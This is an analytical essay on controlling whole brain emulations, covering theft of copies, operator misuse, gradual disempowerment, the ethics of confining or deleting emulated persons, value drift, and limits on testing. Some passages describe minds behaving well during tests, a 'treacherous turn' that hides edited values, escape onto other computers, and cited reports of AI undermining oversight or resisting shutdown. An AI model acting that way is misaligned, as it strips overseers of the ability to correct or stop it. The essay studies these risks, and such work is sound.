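Controlling an emulation can mean being able to start it, pause it, change its speed or delete it. It can also mean deciding how many copies exist and on whose machines, or editing the emulation's memories, moods or goals. Someone can also control what the emulation does in the world through orders, contracts and laws, or by limiting the networks and machines it can reach.

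Four parties might hold these powers: the emulated person, the operator, a state and humanity at large. The operator is whoever runs the computers, such as a company or a laboratory. A state can pass laws, inspect buildings and seize equipment. Humanity at large acts only through institutions like markets, elections and treaties, so it controls emulations only as long as those institutions still respond to what people want.

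A healthy adult today holds most of these powers over herself, and nobody can copy her. An emulation's operator would start with all of them except sure command of what the emulation does, since it could still refuse to work even though it could be deleted. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), in a passage quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022), Sandberg points out that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation. Its survival would depend on hardware it might not control, and someone could copy it without its noticing.

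### Ways of losing control

Loss of control here means that those responsible for a system can no longer stop, correct or limit it. Definitions written for AI differ from this one in ways that matter for emulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in use and found too little agreement for policymakers to act on.

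For emulations, four kinds of event could count:

| What happens | Who loses control | Who may still have it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a copy | The operator and the emulated person, over that copy | The thief |
| An emulation disobeys | The operator, over its actions | The operator, over running, copying and editing |
| An operator misuses an emulation | The state and the public, and often the emulated person | The operator |
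| Emulations gradually take over economic and political life | Humanity at large | Operators, over each emulation separately |

An emulation that disobeys is still under control as long as its operator can stop it. The operator loses control if the emulation gets somewhere they can't stop it, for example onto other people's computers.

An operator could also release an emulation deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists deliberate release by humans among the ways to lose control of AI. This seems more likely with an emulation, since a technician who came to see it as a prisoner might free it out of sympathy.

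These events can be trivial or catastrophic. Apollo Research sorts losses of control by severity, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). A "deviation" does harm, but not on a national scale. A "bounded" loss is severe and hard, but not impossible, to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent. An emulation that lied to its operator and did some damage before being caught would be a deviation. If stolen copies were working in several countries, that might be a bounded loss.

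Gradual takeover is the hardest kind to recognise because there may be no single moment when it happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which discusses AI in general, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. Companies that replace people with AI gain economic power, which they can use to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to care what its citizens want. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a related, passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or fear falling behind competitors.

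*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. For emulations, the equivalent is assuming that they become cheap. The chips for each of the first emulations would cost about a billion dollars. Over five years, that is around $200 million a year, or 4,000 times a salary of $50,000. An emulation that never slept and ran at five times human speed might do the work of about 20 people. Even if the extra speed needed no extra chips, chip prices would have to halve nearly eight times before it could compete for ordinary jobs. This kind of loss of control therefore could not begin with the first emulations unless their work was far more valuable than a typical employee's.

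It is also unclear who would have lost control to whom, because emulated people may count as human. If they do, an economy run entirely by them is in a sense still under human control, even if eight billion biological people have no say in it. Most people who worry about gradual takeover would not find this reassuring, so it is more useful to ask whether the biological population could still stop, correct or limit what emulations do.

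### Three hard cases

Suppose a government orders an emulated engineer to help it spy on its political opponents, and the emulation refuses, as the person it was copied from would have. Nobody can reliably direct it. On a natural reading of the European wording, losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so this is a loss of control. By the definition used here it is not, because the operator can still pause the emulation or cut off its access. That seems the better verdict, since otherwise employees who refuse orders on grounds of conscience would also count as out of control. The verdict would be the same if the order had been just and the refusal selfish, because the definition covers only whether anyone could stop the emulation, not whether anyone should.

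If a court ruled that the emulation was a legal person and forbade the operator to switch it off, the operator would lose control of it. The state would keep control, because the court could change its order and the police could enforce the new one.

Suppose a thief runs a stolen copy of an emulation, and the copy does everything the thief asks. The thief controls the copy, so this case does not meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the copy's rightful operator cannot stop, correct or limit it, and switching off the original leaves the copy running. The thief's victims would be safer if the copy refused to obey, which is a reason to hesitate before making emulations that obey whoever runs them. The theft also wrongs the copy itself. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that pirating a digital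 mind can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

In the last case, an operator edits a copy until it will carry out any order. The operator now holds all four powers, and by either definition nobody responsible for the system has lost control of it. But the emulated person can no longer refuse an order, and other people can no longer rely on that person's conscience. Rulers have needed soldiers, clerks and police officers to carry out their orders, and some of these people refused. A staff of edited copies would remove that check. Bostrom and Shulman would allow autonomous AI security forces only if several parties in society shared control of them, to reduce the danger of a coup.

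Editing also weakens the evidence that the copy is safe. If the operator chose the original person for her honesty, her record is only weak evidence of how the copy will behave after someone changes its character.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss by itself. The case of the edited copy similarly suggests that a state could lose control of events to a human operator even if the emulations involved had no goals of their own.

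### Emulation compared with AI built from scratch

Engineers choose how to train a de novo AI, but they can't be sure which goals will result. An individual emulation would inherit its goals from the person scanned, so its makers' main choice is whom to scan. If the copy is accurate, that person's past behavior would tell them a good deal about the emulation's goals. They would know much less about the goals of a generic emulation averaged from many people, because no one has seen how such a mind behaves. Inherited human goals could still be unsafe.

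Neither emulations nor AI systems are clearly easier to interpret yet. The operator can inspect every number in both and may not know what any of them mean. AI researchers are working on this, although they disagree about how far the work can go, as Bradley and Saad (2024) note in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. For emulations, neuroscience provides a partial map of which parts of the brain do what. A working emulation would also give researchers a complete record of every neuron's activity, which they have never had from a living brain. They might therefore quickly get better at reading and editing emulations once the first one existed.

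Our experience with people is a clearer advantage of emulation. People have spent their whole history learning how human beings behave when bored, jealous or afraid, and they have known capable AI for only a few years. But all that experience is with people who grow old and can't be copied, so it may not always apply to emulations. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of legal deterrence, which works by threatening people individually and may fail with groups of minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal. An emulation with a dozen copies elsewhere might not fear deletion much, though nobody knows how a person would feel in that position.

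A system that knows it is being tested can behave well until its release, and an emulated person would be as capable of this as any AI. For an emulation of a specific person, evaluators can also consider how the original behaved over decades, mostly without being tested. That record is a guide to the emulation's behavior only if the copy is accurate, nobody has edited it, and its new circumstances don't change it.

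Test results from one copy also carry over to other copies less well than they might. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if an AI's goals do not refer to itself, its copies will all want the same thing. Most people's goals do refer to themselves, so if a woman wants to keep her own house and marriage, each of her copies will want that same house and marriage for herself. Testing one copy alone would not reveal how she would treat the others.

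The existing rules fit neither system well, but for different reasons. Some rules for de novo AI, such as the European code, explicitly address loss of control. Laws protecting human beings from killing, kidnapping and forced labour are much older, but no court has had to decide whether they apply to emulations, because no emulation exists. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that contract law would need updating for people with copies, and a Gizmodo report on one of his talks raises the question of who would own a brain scan.

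Research rules leave gaps too. Chomanski reports that the philosopher John Basl wrote in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness had no oversight designed to protect its subjects. Even if the main US animal welfare law were extended to emulations, it might not protect a mouse emulation, the usual last step before a human one, because the law excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

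All the evidence of systems working against human control comes from de novo AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that today's AI systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, and it cites research on whether they can replicate themselves or resist being shut down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become better since January 2025 at planning and at undermining oversight, which makes them harder to evaluate. There is no comparable evidence on whether emulations would work against human control.

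### When control becomes a wrong

An operator can control ordinary software by isolating, testing, altering or deleting it without wronging anyone, but the same steps may be crimes if the software is a person. Sandberg reasons by analogy with the biological original. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he argues that where it would be wrong to pull the plug on a person, it is wrong to do so to the person's emulation. He saw that this could be awkward for researchers, because early emulations might be mentally ill or damaged, and a laboratory could end up caring for many incurable patients that it was not allowed to switch off.

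Bradley and Saad illustrate the problem with an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her makers build her in 2080 from the combined brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They keep her in a sealed virtual environment and trick her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. They erase her memories after each test and induce fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They delete unsatisfactory versions of her, then sell her work. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her.

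The story is not meant as a forecast, and parts of it are extreme. One stage gives Emma about ten million years of experience in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, this would take about a million copies running side by side, on some 34 billion H100s. But the moral argument doesn't depend on those numbers, since deceiving, imprisoning or killing even one innocent person is wrong.

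| Safety measure for software | The same thing done to a person | A milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it on an isolated computer | Imprisonment without a crime | A fixed term, with company and outside contact |
| Delete a version that fails a test | Killing | Pause the version and store it |
| Adjust its goals | Brainwashing | Make only changes that an earlier saved version approves |
| Stage false situations | Systematic deception | Tests that the person agreed to in advance |
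| Record everything it does | Total surveillance | Inspectors that report crimes and forget the rest |
| Sell its work | Coerced labour | Pay, and freedom to refuse |

Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively proposed storing minds, asking earlier versions and using forgetful inspectors. Each milder version provides somewhat less control. For example, a person who has agreed to tests will expect them, and a person who is free to refuse work may refuse the work that matters most.

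One defence of the harsher measures is that humanity may protect itself from a dangerous mind. Bradley and Saad answer that many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone, that the later ones posed no immediate threat, and that her makers had created the danger themselves. They compare deleting her to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could one day cause a catastrophe. This reply is strong against deletion but weaker against confinement, because states quarantine innocent people who carry dangerous diseases, if they treat them decently and release them when the danger has passed. Bradley and Saad accept that there may be ethical ways to make such systems safe, and they want developers to wait until someone has found them.

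Pausing gives an emulation's operator an option that no prison has. A paused emulation would not suffer or notice time passing, and its operator would give up very little safety. Bostrom and Shulman compare resuming an emulation to waking someone from a coma, and they suggest saving the states of early minds so that society can compensate them for their restrictions once strict precautions are no longer needed. But the pause may never end, and even if it does, the emulation could wake to find everyone it knew dead.

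### Consent and ownership

Many of these measures would be less troubling if the person had agreed to them before the scan. Whether that agreement binds the emulation depends on whether the two are the same person. *Replication Ethics* treats this as an open question, since even a conscious emulation of someone's brain might not be that person. If they are the same person, Chomanski suggests, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance. If not, the emulation is a new person who has agreed to nothing. Even if the emulation is the same person, consent given years earlier would be a poor basis for permanent obedience, because people are normally allowed to change their minds and leave a job.

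Fresh consent from the emulation is not always enough either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it. But its makers might engineer that consent, and if employers wanted docile workers, one unusually compliant person could copy herself so many times that the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask whether it is objectionable to design a mind's preferences so that it will agree. They note that parents routinely teach their children values, but that using genetic engineering to instil particular dispositions would be more controversial. Editing an emulated adult looks worse than both, because it overrides values the person already has. Asking an earlier saved version to approve the edit would offer some protection, but whoever holds the copies also chooses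 which version to ask.

Sandberg's remedy is to give emulated people strict privacy and legal protection for the hardware they run on, which is in a sense their body, or ownership of it. He adds that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski doubts that this is enough, because the people who enforce such laws could abuse their power just as operators could. He draws on the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, who defines one person as vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An emulation that needs computing time from a single operator fits this definition. Chomanski sketches a remedy that gives emulations alternatives. They would earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, or move to whichever country treated them best.

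That scheme protects only emulations that can leave, and an operator who controls copying and the network can prevent them from leaving. It would also work badly for an emulation whose skills nobody wanted to pay for. Where it worked, it would reduce both abuse and the operator's control. An emulation that owned its hardware, ran in encrypted form and could move abroad would be hard to exploit, and for the same reasons hard to stop. Bostrom and Shulman's inspectors are meant to protect emulations from exploitation while still allowing oversight. A digital mind with full access would audit a private computer, report any crimes it found, and then discard its memories of everything else. Much would also depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in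 computing power, and destabilising if computing power is easy to steal.

Political rights create a similar conflict. If every copy had a vote, anyone who could afford enough copies could win an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes duplicates might have to share her voting power with them, so that a woman with 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy. They defend this by asking what humans would accept if they could duplicate themselves. By that test the rule is fair to the woman, who chose to make the copies, but it is harder to defend to a copy, who had no part in the decision and may now disagree with her.

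### If nobody is there

All of this assumes that an emulation has interests. It may have none if Ned Block is right that consciousness depends on the brain's biological material. Bostrom and Shulman disagree and hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human would be conscious. According to *Replication Ethics*, an emulation that is not conscious presumably has no ethical weight, so deleting it would be no worse than deleting a spreadsheet. But in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom note that on some accounts a being can matter morally without consciousness. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status.

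Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He recommends assuming that emulated animals feel what the real animals feel and giving them virtual painkillers, a precaution that requires little sacrifice. Bradley and Saad apply similar caution to human emulations, holding that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. An operator who wrongly treats an emulation as a mere program may commit slavery or killing on a large scale. But caution about human emulations can also be risky. If a state wrongly treats one as a person, with its own hardware and a right to keep running, people may give up the power to stop a dangerous machine to protect something that feels nothing.

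## Whether an emulation would keep human values

If an operator could no longer stop an emulation, the outcome would depend largely on what the emulation wanted. Supporters of emulation argue that it would want roughly what people want. Nobody knows how to write human values into a program, but a copied brain would already contain them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a classic version of this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He discusses four ways to give a very powerful AI acceptable motives, which *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) goes through in turn. One of them, augmentation, starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. An emulated person is an obvious candidate. The argument that this would make the control problem easier has three premises:

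1. A faithful copy of a person has that person's values.
2. A well-chosen person's values are safe enough in a very powerful agent.
3. Those values survive high speed, isolation, copying and self-modification.

If all three premises are true, a powerful emulation of the right person would be safe enough to run. But someone who gave each premise an independent 80% chance should give the whole argument only about 51%. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a later chapter, Bostrom also points out that humans are often not very nice, and thinks that preserving someone's values might take a more exact copy than producing a useful worker would.

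A faithful copy of a person would have that person's values almost by definition, because an emulation reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and values are among those causes. The dispute is over whether anyone could make a copy that faithful.

### Errors that change a character

Mistakes in different parts of the functional model would have different effects. People who lose a lot of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes this as a sign that moment-to-moment signalling can tolerate errors. The update rules look more delicate. SSRI antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, and lack of sleep both make it harder to form memories. By analogy, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably remain coherent and recognisable,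 but it would learn and regulate its emotions differently and slowly develop a different personality, like someone who had taken a drug for years.

A participant in *Superintelligence 14*, another discussion from the same reading group, points out that brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically. This makes the evidence about injuries less reassuring, because a patient may speak fluently and still have become a different sort of person. An emulation that talks sensibly could likewise have lost some of the original's values, even if its update rules were right.

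The memo's genetic example is weaker than its drug examples. According to the memo, a one-amino-acid variant of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, "measurably affects cognitive style". Many early reported effects of single genetic variants on thinking shrank or disappeared when researchers tested more people. Even if this effect is real, both variants are common in healthy people, so an emulation with the wrong one would still be well within the normal human range. The example is a reason to expect small differences from the original, but not dangerous ones.

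Errors that have no counterpart in living people are more worrying. A drug acts on a brain in which everything else still works, but wrong update rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can reach, and nobody can predict how it would then behave. According to the memo, it is quite possible that the result would be someone "effectively drunk or insane". People would notice that, but they might miss a gradual change in an emulation that seemed just like the original but cared slightly less about other people each month.

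A made-up example shows how such an error could escape notice. Suppose each day of learning moves the emulation's character away from what the original's would have become by 0.1% of the difference between two ordinary people. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel out and the total grows with the square root of the number of days, but if they all point the same way, it grows in proportion to the number of days.

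| Time the emulation has lived | Random errors | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One year | 1.9% | 37% |
| Five years | 4.3% | 183% |

The two cases look identical after a day. After five years, the emulation with one-directional errors differs more from the person it should have become than two strangers differ from each other. Running at five times human speed, it would reach that point in one calendar year. Living brains have processes that pull their activity back towards normal. An accurate copy would have them too, and they might stop the drift early, but the modellers could get these processes wrong too.

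Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that even an emulation built to replicate a specific person would develop differently from the original over time. His reasons include random noise in neurons and the possibility that brains rely on analogue computation, which a digital computer can only approximate. This difference doesn't by itself threaten values, as long as the copy develops in a way the original could have.

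### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Brain emulation projects will probably never have all the data they want. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording single cells throughout a living human brain may never be possible. Researchers may be tempted to build the parts of the model they understand and let machine learning adjust the unknown numbers until the whole model behaves well.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that using training to set a model's unknown numbers would undermine the main reason to think an emulation would be safe. Training needs a target, and a model's performance is much easier to measure than how closely its inner workings match a human brain's. Many settings of the unknown numbers would produce good performance, but few of them match a real brain. Training would therefore add ability much faster than likeness to a human.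 The result might resemble a person for about 30 seconds and then become steadily more alien.

The delay arises because nearly everything an emulation does in its first half-minute depends on wiring and memories that the scan captured, while much of what it does after a week depends on what it has learned since it was switched on. It learned those things through rules that the training process found. Training the model to imitate the original person's recorded behaviour would help somewhat, but the records would not show how she would learn from a situation she had never been in.

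Researchers already train models of insects this way. The essay cites two fly models from 2024. Lappalainen and colleagues trained one to perform a task, and Cowley and colleagues fitted the other to overall behaviour. This is a sensible way to study flies because their values don't affect anyone's safety.

Not all machine learning carries this risk. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. A network that learned such a relationship would make predictions about real synapses that other researchers could check one at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues prefer this approach for large brains. The essay replies that the experiment recovers only one electrical property, and that the slower changes inside neurons would be harder to infer from a picture. Experiments on neurons in dishes could supply some of the missing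 measurements. The danger therefore depends on how much of the model researchers fit to small, local measurements rather than to the behaviour of the whole.

Whether an emulation would keep human values also depends on which parts of the brain its builders have to guess. A neuroscience-minded critic commenting under the essay thinks that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, while innate drives come from a few thousand small groups of neurons that each do something different, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that scientists carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 would take 300 years.

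This is one person's theory, and he uses it to argue for mapping more brains. If he is right, modellers filling gaps could reuse what they learned about one patch of cortex in the next, but they would need separate data for each drive. They might therefore get a person's intelligence right long before her compassion. A complete copy would include her compassion even if nobody understood it, but an incomplete copy could lack it and still be very capable.

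Cost would push in the same direction. By the memo's estimate, a faithful emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour to run, so its owner would have a strong reason to replace it with a smaller neural network trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly cheap to distil. It is much less clear that anyone could distil the way a person's beliefs and attachments change over years, and collecting the training data might mean running the emulation through those years first. An employer who needed accounts checked or software written would have little reason to pay for that.

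### How anyone could check the copy

A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says there is no scientific consensus on how good a copy would have to be. He warns that people could hand control of their lives to a digital model that is not really them.

Shores retells a famous story about uploading from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. A surgeon exposes the brain of a patient who stays awake, and a computer learns to imitate the top layer of neurons. To test the imitation, the computer takes over from that layer for a while. If the patient feels no change, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next one.

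This procedure is attractive because the original can object. But a patient on an operating table can report only on the last few minutes, and the effects of wrong update rules might take months to appear. She would also have to judge the change with a mind that the computer was already partly running. The scanning methods that researchers now expect to use destroy the brain before the emulation starts, so the original and the emulation could never exist at the same time.

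Evaluators would have to compare the emulation with what people knew about the original. Different comparisons would catch different mistakes.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about private memories | Errors in the wiring | Errors in how the emulation learns |
| Weeks of contact with family and friends | Changes in mood, humour or warmth | Values that rarely come up in daily life |
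| Giving it decisions the original once faced | Changes in judgement | Conduct in situations the original never met |
| Comparing emulated animals with living ones | Systematic errors in the update rules | Anything found only in humans |

If an emulation grew bitter after a year, investigators would struggle to tell whether its update rules were wrong or whether anyone would grow bitter in its position. They could not compare it with the original person over the same year, because the original would be dead.

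Researchers will need to emulate animals before they try a human, which would help them test whether emulations keep the values of the original. They could give emulated and living mice the same experiences and see whether both groups learned, calmed down and cared for their young in the same way. The results would be good evidence about the general rules of learning, but very little evidence about how an emulated person would treat people she no longer needed.

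Human tests over long periods would be extremely expensive. At five times human speed, a year of an emulation's life takes 73 days and costs about $70 million. If the update rules distorted every emulation in the same way, a single run might reveal it. Rare failures need many runs. When *N* independent runs all go well, the highest failure rate *p* that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

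(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05.

Twenty successful runs would cost $1.4 billion and would not rule out a failure rate as high as about 14%. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 successful runs, costing $210 billion. Each run would also be a person who had lived for a year and might want to go on living, so the programme would face the same moral objections as the tests on Emma, the imaginary emulation that Bradley and Saad describe.

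### What a generic emulation would want

All these checks compare the copy with the original person. A generic emulation has no original, and its values are even harder to predict.

A modeller trying to pool two people's brains would find no matching neurons to pair up, so there is no simple way to average the synapses that store one person's loyalty to her family with those that store the other's. And if one person thinks eating meat is murder and the other farms pigs, it is unclear what the average of their views would be, or whether any human being could hold it.

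Modellers would probably combine typical cell properties and update rules with wiring that followed general human patterns. But if differences in people's values lie mostly in their individual wiring, pooling data from several donors would discard much of what made any one of them trustworthy. The resulting emulation might have human drives such as hunger, fear and a wish for company, but lack what the donors' upbringing taught them about handling those drives.

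The makers would then have to raise the emulation, choosing its experiences and rewarding what they liked. This would be much more like training a de novo AI than copying a trusted colleague. Humans' long practice at raising children would be an advantage, but no one has raised a mind that started with an adult-sized brain and no childhood.

### Power and the choice of person

A perfect copy of a good person would also have her faults. Another commenter on the essay points out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. Emulated people who enhanced themselves could create more inequality than any society has known.

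People behave decently partly out of sympathy and habit, and partly because they need others to cooperate with them and fear punishment. A lifetime of good conduct doesn't show how much each reason contributed, because no human being has ever been free of all outside pressure. A very powerful emulation might be, and its conduct would be the first real evidence of how much decency remains without that pressure.

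This limits how much selection can achieve. Suppose that 5% of candidates would abuse unchecked power, and that screening rejects 80% of them and 20% of the good candidates. Only 1.3% of those who passed would be abusers. But if the tendency appears only once someone has power, screening might reject just 30% of the abusers and still reject 20% of the rest. Then 4.4% of those who passed would be abusers, only slightly below the 5% expected from choosing at random.

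The candidates would also be atypical. Early scans would destroy the brain, so volunteers might be dying, unusually fond of risk, or strongly drawn to the abilities of an emulation. If 20% of them would abuse power, so would about 18% of those who passed the same weak screening. Using brains preserved after death would provide more candidates, but nobody could interview those people.

Whoever pays for the scan has a say in who is copied. A safety committee might look for modesty and a willingness to give up power, while a company might prefer someone productive who never complains. A ruler would want someone loyal to him. The argument for emulation depends on choosing the person well, and these funders would disagree about what that means.

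Defenders can reply that an emulation's values need only be safe enough, and that the alternative is a kind of mind nobody has met. Human minds are very similar compared with the range of minds engineers could build. Most of what people want, such as love, status or being remembered, requires other people to exist, and even tyrants usually want subjects. If an emulation of a flawed person took control, the result might well be a dictatorship, but probably not human extinction through the ruler's indifference.

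That is a good reply to fears of extinction but a weak one to other fears. People can be vindictive and can enjoy humiliating their enemies, whereas a machine that was indifferent to humans would have no reason to keep anyone alive to make them suffer. Human values therefore make extinction less likely but may make deliberate cruelty more likely. Giving power to several emulated people who had to agree would be safer than trusting one, provided they really differed and did not all defer to the most forceful among them.

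### Living fast and for a very long time

Even a well-chosen person's values can change. An emulation that ran at five times human speed for 30 years would live through 150 more years of experience. Someone scanned at 40 would have the memories of a 190-year-old, in a brain that aged only if the modellers made it age. No human brain has had to keep learning for that long, so nobody knows whether the emulation would stay sane or still care about the same things. An unlimited lifespan might also make it patient, which could be good or bad.

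High speed would isolate the emulation from biological people, though not much at first. At five times human speed, a friend's one-minute answer would take five minutes, and a week without her would feel like five. People have kept up friendships by letter under worse conditions. At 1,000 times human speed, the same answer would take almost 17 hours. But by the memo's estimate, beyond 100 times human speed, sending signals between the chips would use up all the available time. The first emulations would therefore be isolated mainly if their operators isolated them.

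Another doubt in the memo is whether even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. This is a fair concern about the long run, but there is a partial remedy. An operator could start one emulation at normal speed, let it see its friends, leave its brain unedited, and save its state every week. If it began to change for the worse, the operator could pause it and wake an earlier version. This works only while somebody is watching closely enough to notice the change and still has the power to act.

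### Editing oneself

Editing an emulation's mind is a bigger threat to its values than the passage of time, because edits can change a mind much faster. An emulation might edit itself to concentrate better, or its operator might make the edits. Making it superintelligent would require much larger changes.

The simplest way to make an emulation more intelligent is trial and error. The experimenter copies the emulation, randomly changes some of the numbers in each copy, tests the copies, keeps the highest scorer and repeats the process. This could succeed without anyone understanding how the brain works. But a reasoning test wouldn't screen out a change that made the emulation colder as well as cleverer. Most random changes to a brain would do harm, so the method would also produce many damaged people. If an emulation were willing to do this to copies of itself, that would be some evidence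 that its values were already poor.

Deliberate editing would be more precise, but its side effects would still be hard to predict. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that small biochemical changes alter personality, and that making somebody much more intelligent is a far larger change. The effects would probably be harder to interpret than in a synthetic system whose structure engineers control. The *Superintelligence 14* participant who raised brain injuries also warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. An emulation of a decent person might do this if an edit changed its values and it realised that admitting the change would get the edit reversed.

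*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is more hopeful. It grants that an emulation could accidentally damage its own values, or that power could corrupt it, but concludes that self-modification could probably go well with safeguards. The obvious safeguard is to review each edit. If each edit has a chance *q* of harming the emulation's values without anyone noticing, the chance that its values survive *n* edits is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, they have a 37% chance of surviving 100 edits. If careful review cut *q* to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 90%.

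If each version of an emulation approves only the next one, every step can look harmless while the emulation ends up very different from the original. The unedited original is a better judge, and operators could wake a saved copy of it to question each new version. The copy could judge well while the differences were small, but it would eventually have to judge a mind far more intelligent than itself, which might be able to persuade it of almost anything.

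A change in values can also be good. People often become kinder as they learn, and a rule against all change would prevent that. One commenter on the essay notes that every generation hands the world to the next without proof that its values will last, and he thinks it is enough for a successor to have a good disposition. The essay's author replies that we can rely on human successors because they are human, and that making a new kind of mind with values we like is a different challenge.

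Both views give some reason to trust an unedited emulation, if the copy is accurate. The author's reply also suggests that this trust should shrink with each major edit, because each one makes the mind less human. An emulation could avoid the problem for a while by using better tools instead of editing its brain, just as people use calculators and assistants. It would then be much less powerful than the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind, but it might still be useful.

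### Whether language models are easier to check

The case for emulation rests on the assumption that human minds are easier to trust because people know them well. The 2026 memo disputes this, arguing that by the time anyone emulates a human, researchers will have put far more work into designing, aligning and testing language models, and that they can already see much more of what goes on inside these models.

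An older version of this objection assumed that engineers would design AI carefully. *Superintelligence 27* includes the point that they can design an AI to be understandable, and a participant in *Superintelligence 14* expected them to be able to trace an engineered AI's values but not an emulation's. Language models did not turn out like that, because training produces billions of numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

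People can see those numbers without understanding them. Researchers can already record every activation inside current AI systems. They can match some patterns of activity inside a language model to particular concepts, and can change what the model does by strengthening or weakening those patterns, but they can't yet read off its goals reliably. One commenter on the essay goes too far in saying that people have no theory of how these systems think. The operator of the first emulation would have a similar record of its neurons, but no practice at interpreting such a record.

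Understanding the brain better before copying it would help. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes an emulation whose program has sensibly labelled parts, such as a "value function" or the status of the immune system. A reader of that program could find where the brain registers reward. But the person's own beliefs and desires would still be in enormous tables of unlabelled numbers from the scan. Engineers similarly know what each component of a language model computes, but not what the trained numbers represent.

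Language models are far easier to test than emulations. About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand in the situations tested. If each trial takes an emulation one hour at normal speed, the 3,000 trials would cost $120 million. The memo estimates that a leading language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, so 3,000 trials of that length would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Developers can also retrain a model that fails and test it again the same day, but doing the same to an emulated person might be a crime.

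However, developers would learn little from even a million tests of an AI model if it recognised most of them as tests and behaved differently during them. The makers of an accurate emulation would also have evidence of how the original person behaved outside tests.

The memo is therefore right that people can test language models far more thoroughly than emulations, but it has not shown that people understand the models' goals. If an emulation were accurate and unedited, its makers would probably know more about its goals than developers now know about a language model's. They would lose that advantage if large parts of the emulation were machine-learned, because the original person's record would no longer be a guide to its goals, and hardly anyone could afford to test it enough to discover them.

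## How copying, speed and insecure computers could end control

An accurate, unedited copy of a decent person should be about as safe as she was, but a million copies of her might not be. People can restrain one another partly because nobody can be in two places at once, think a thousand times faster than everyone else, or be stolen by someone copying a file. Emulation could change all of this, and how quickly would depend on how many emulations could run soon after the first one worked.

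### How many emulations there would be at the start

The hardware surplus, which Sandberg calls overshoot, is the computing power available when emulation first works, beyond what one emulation needs. His model measures it as the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computers could run at that time. He uses a million dollars because an emulation at roughly that price could compete with a human worker.

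The surplus depends on which technology arrives last. If the scan and the neuroscience are ready before the computers, someone will run the first emulation as soon as a project can afford the hardware. The model's budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion, so a million dollars then buys between a thousandth of an emulation and a whole one. If computers are ready first, they keep getting cheaper while the scientists work, and the surplus can become enormous.

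In at least half of Sandberg's scenarios, a million dollars pays to run fewer than 1,000 emulations. In the top quarter it pays for several billion or more, and in the top tenth for at least 10¹⁶, which is over a million for every person alive. In the most extreme cases, the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple and the breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg questions how plausible these cases are.

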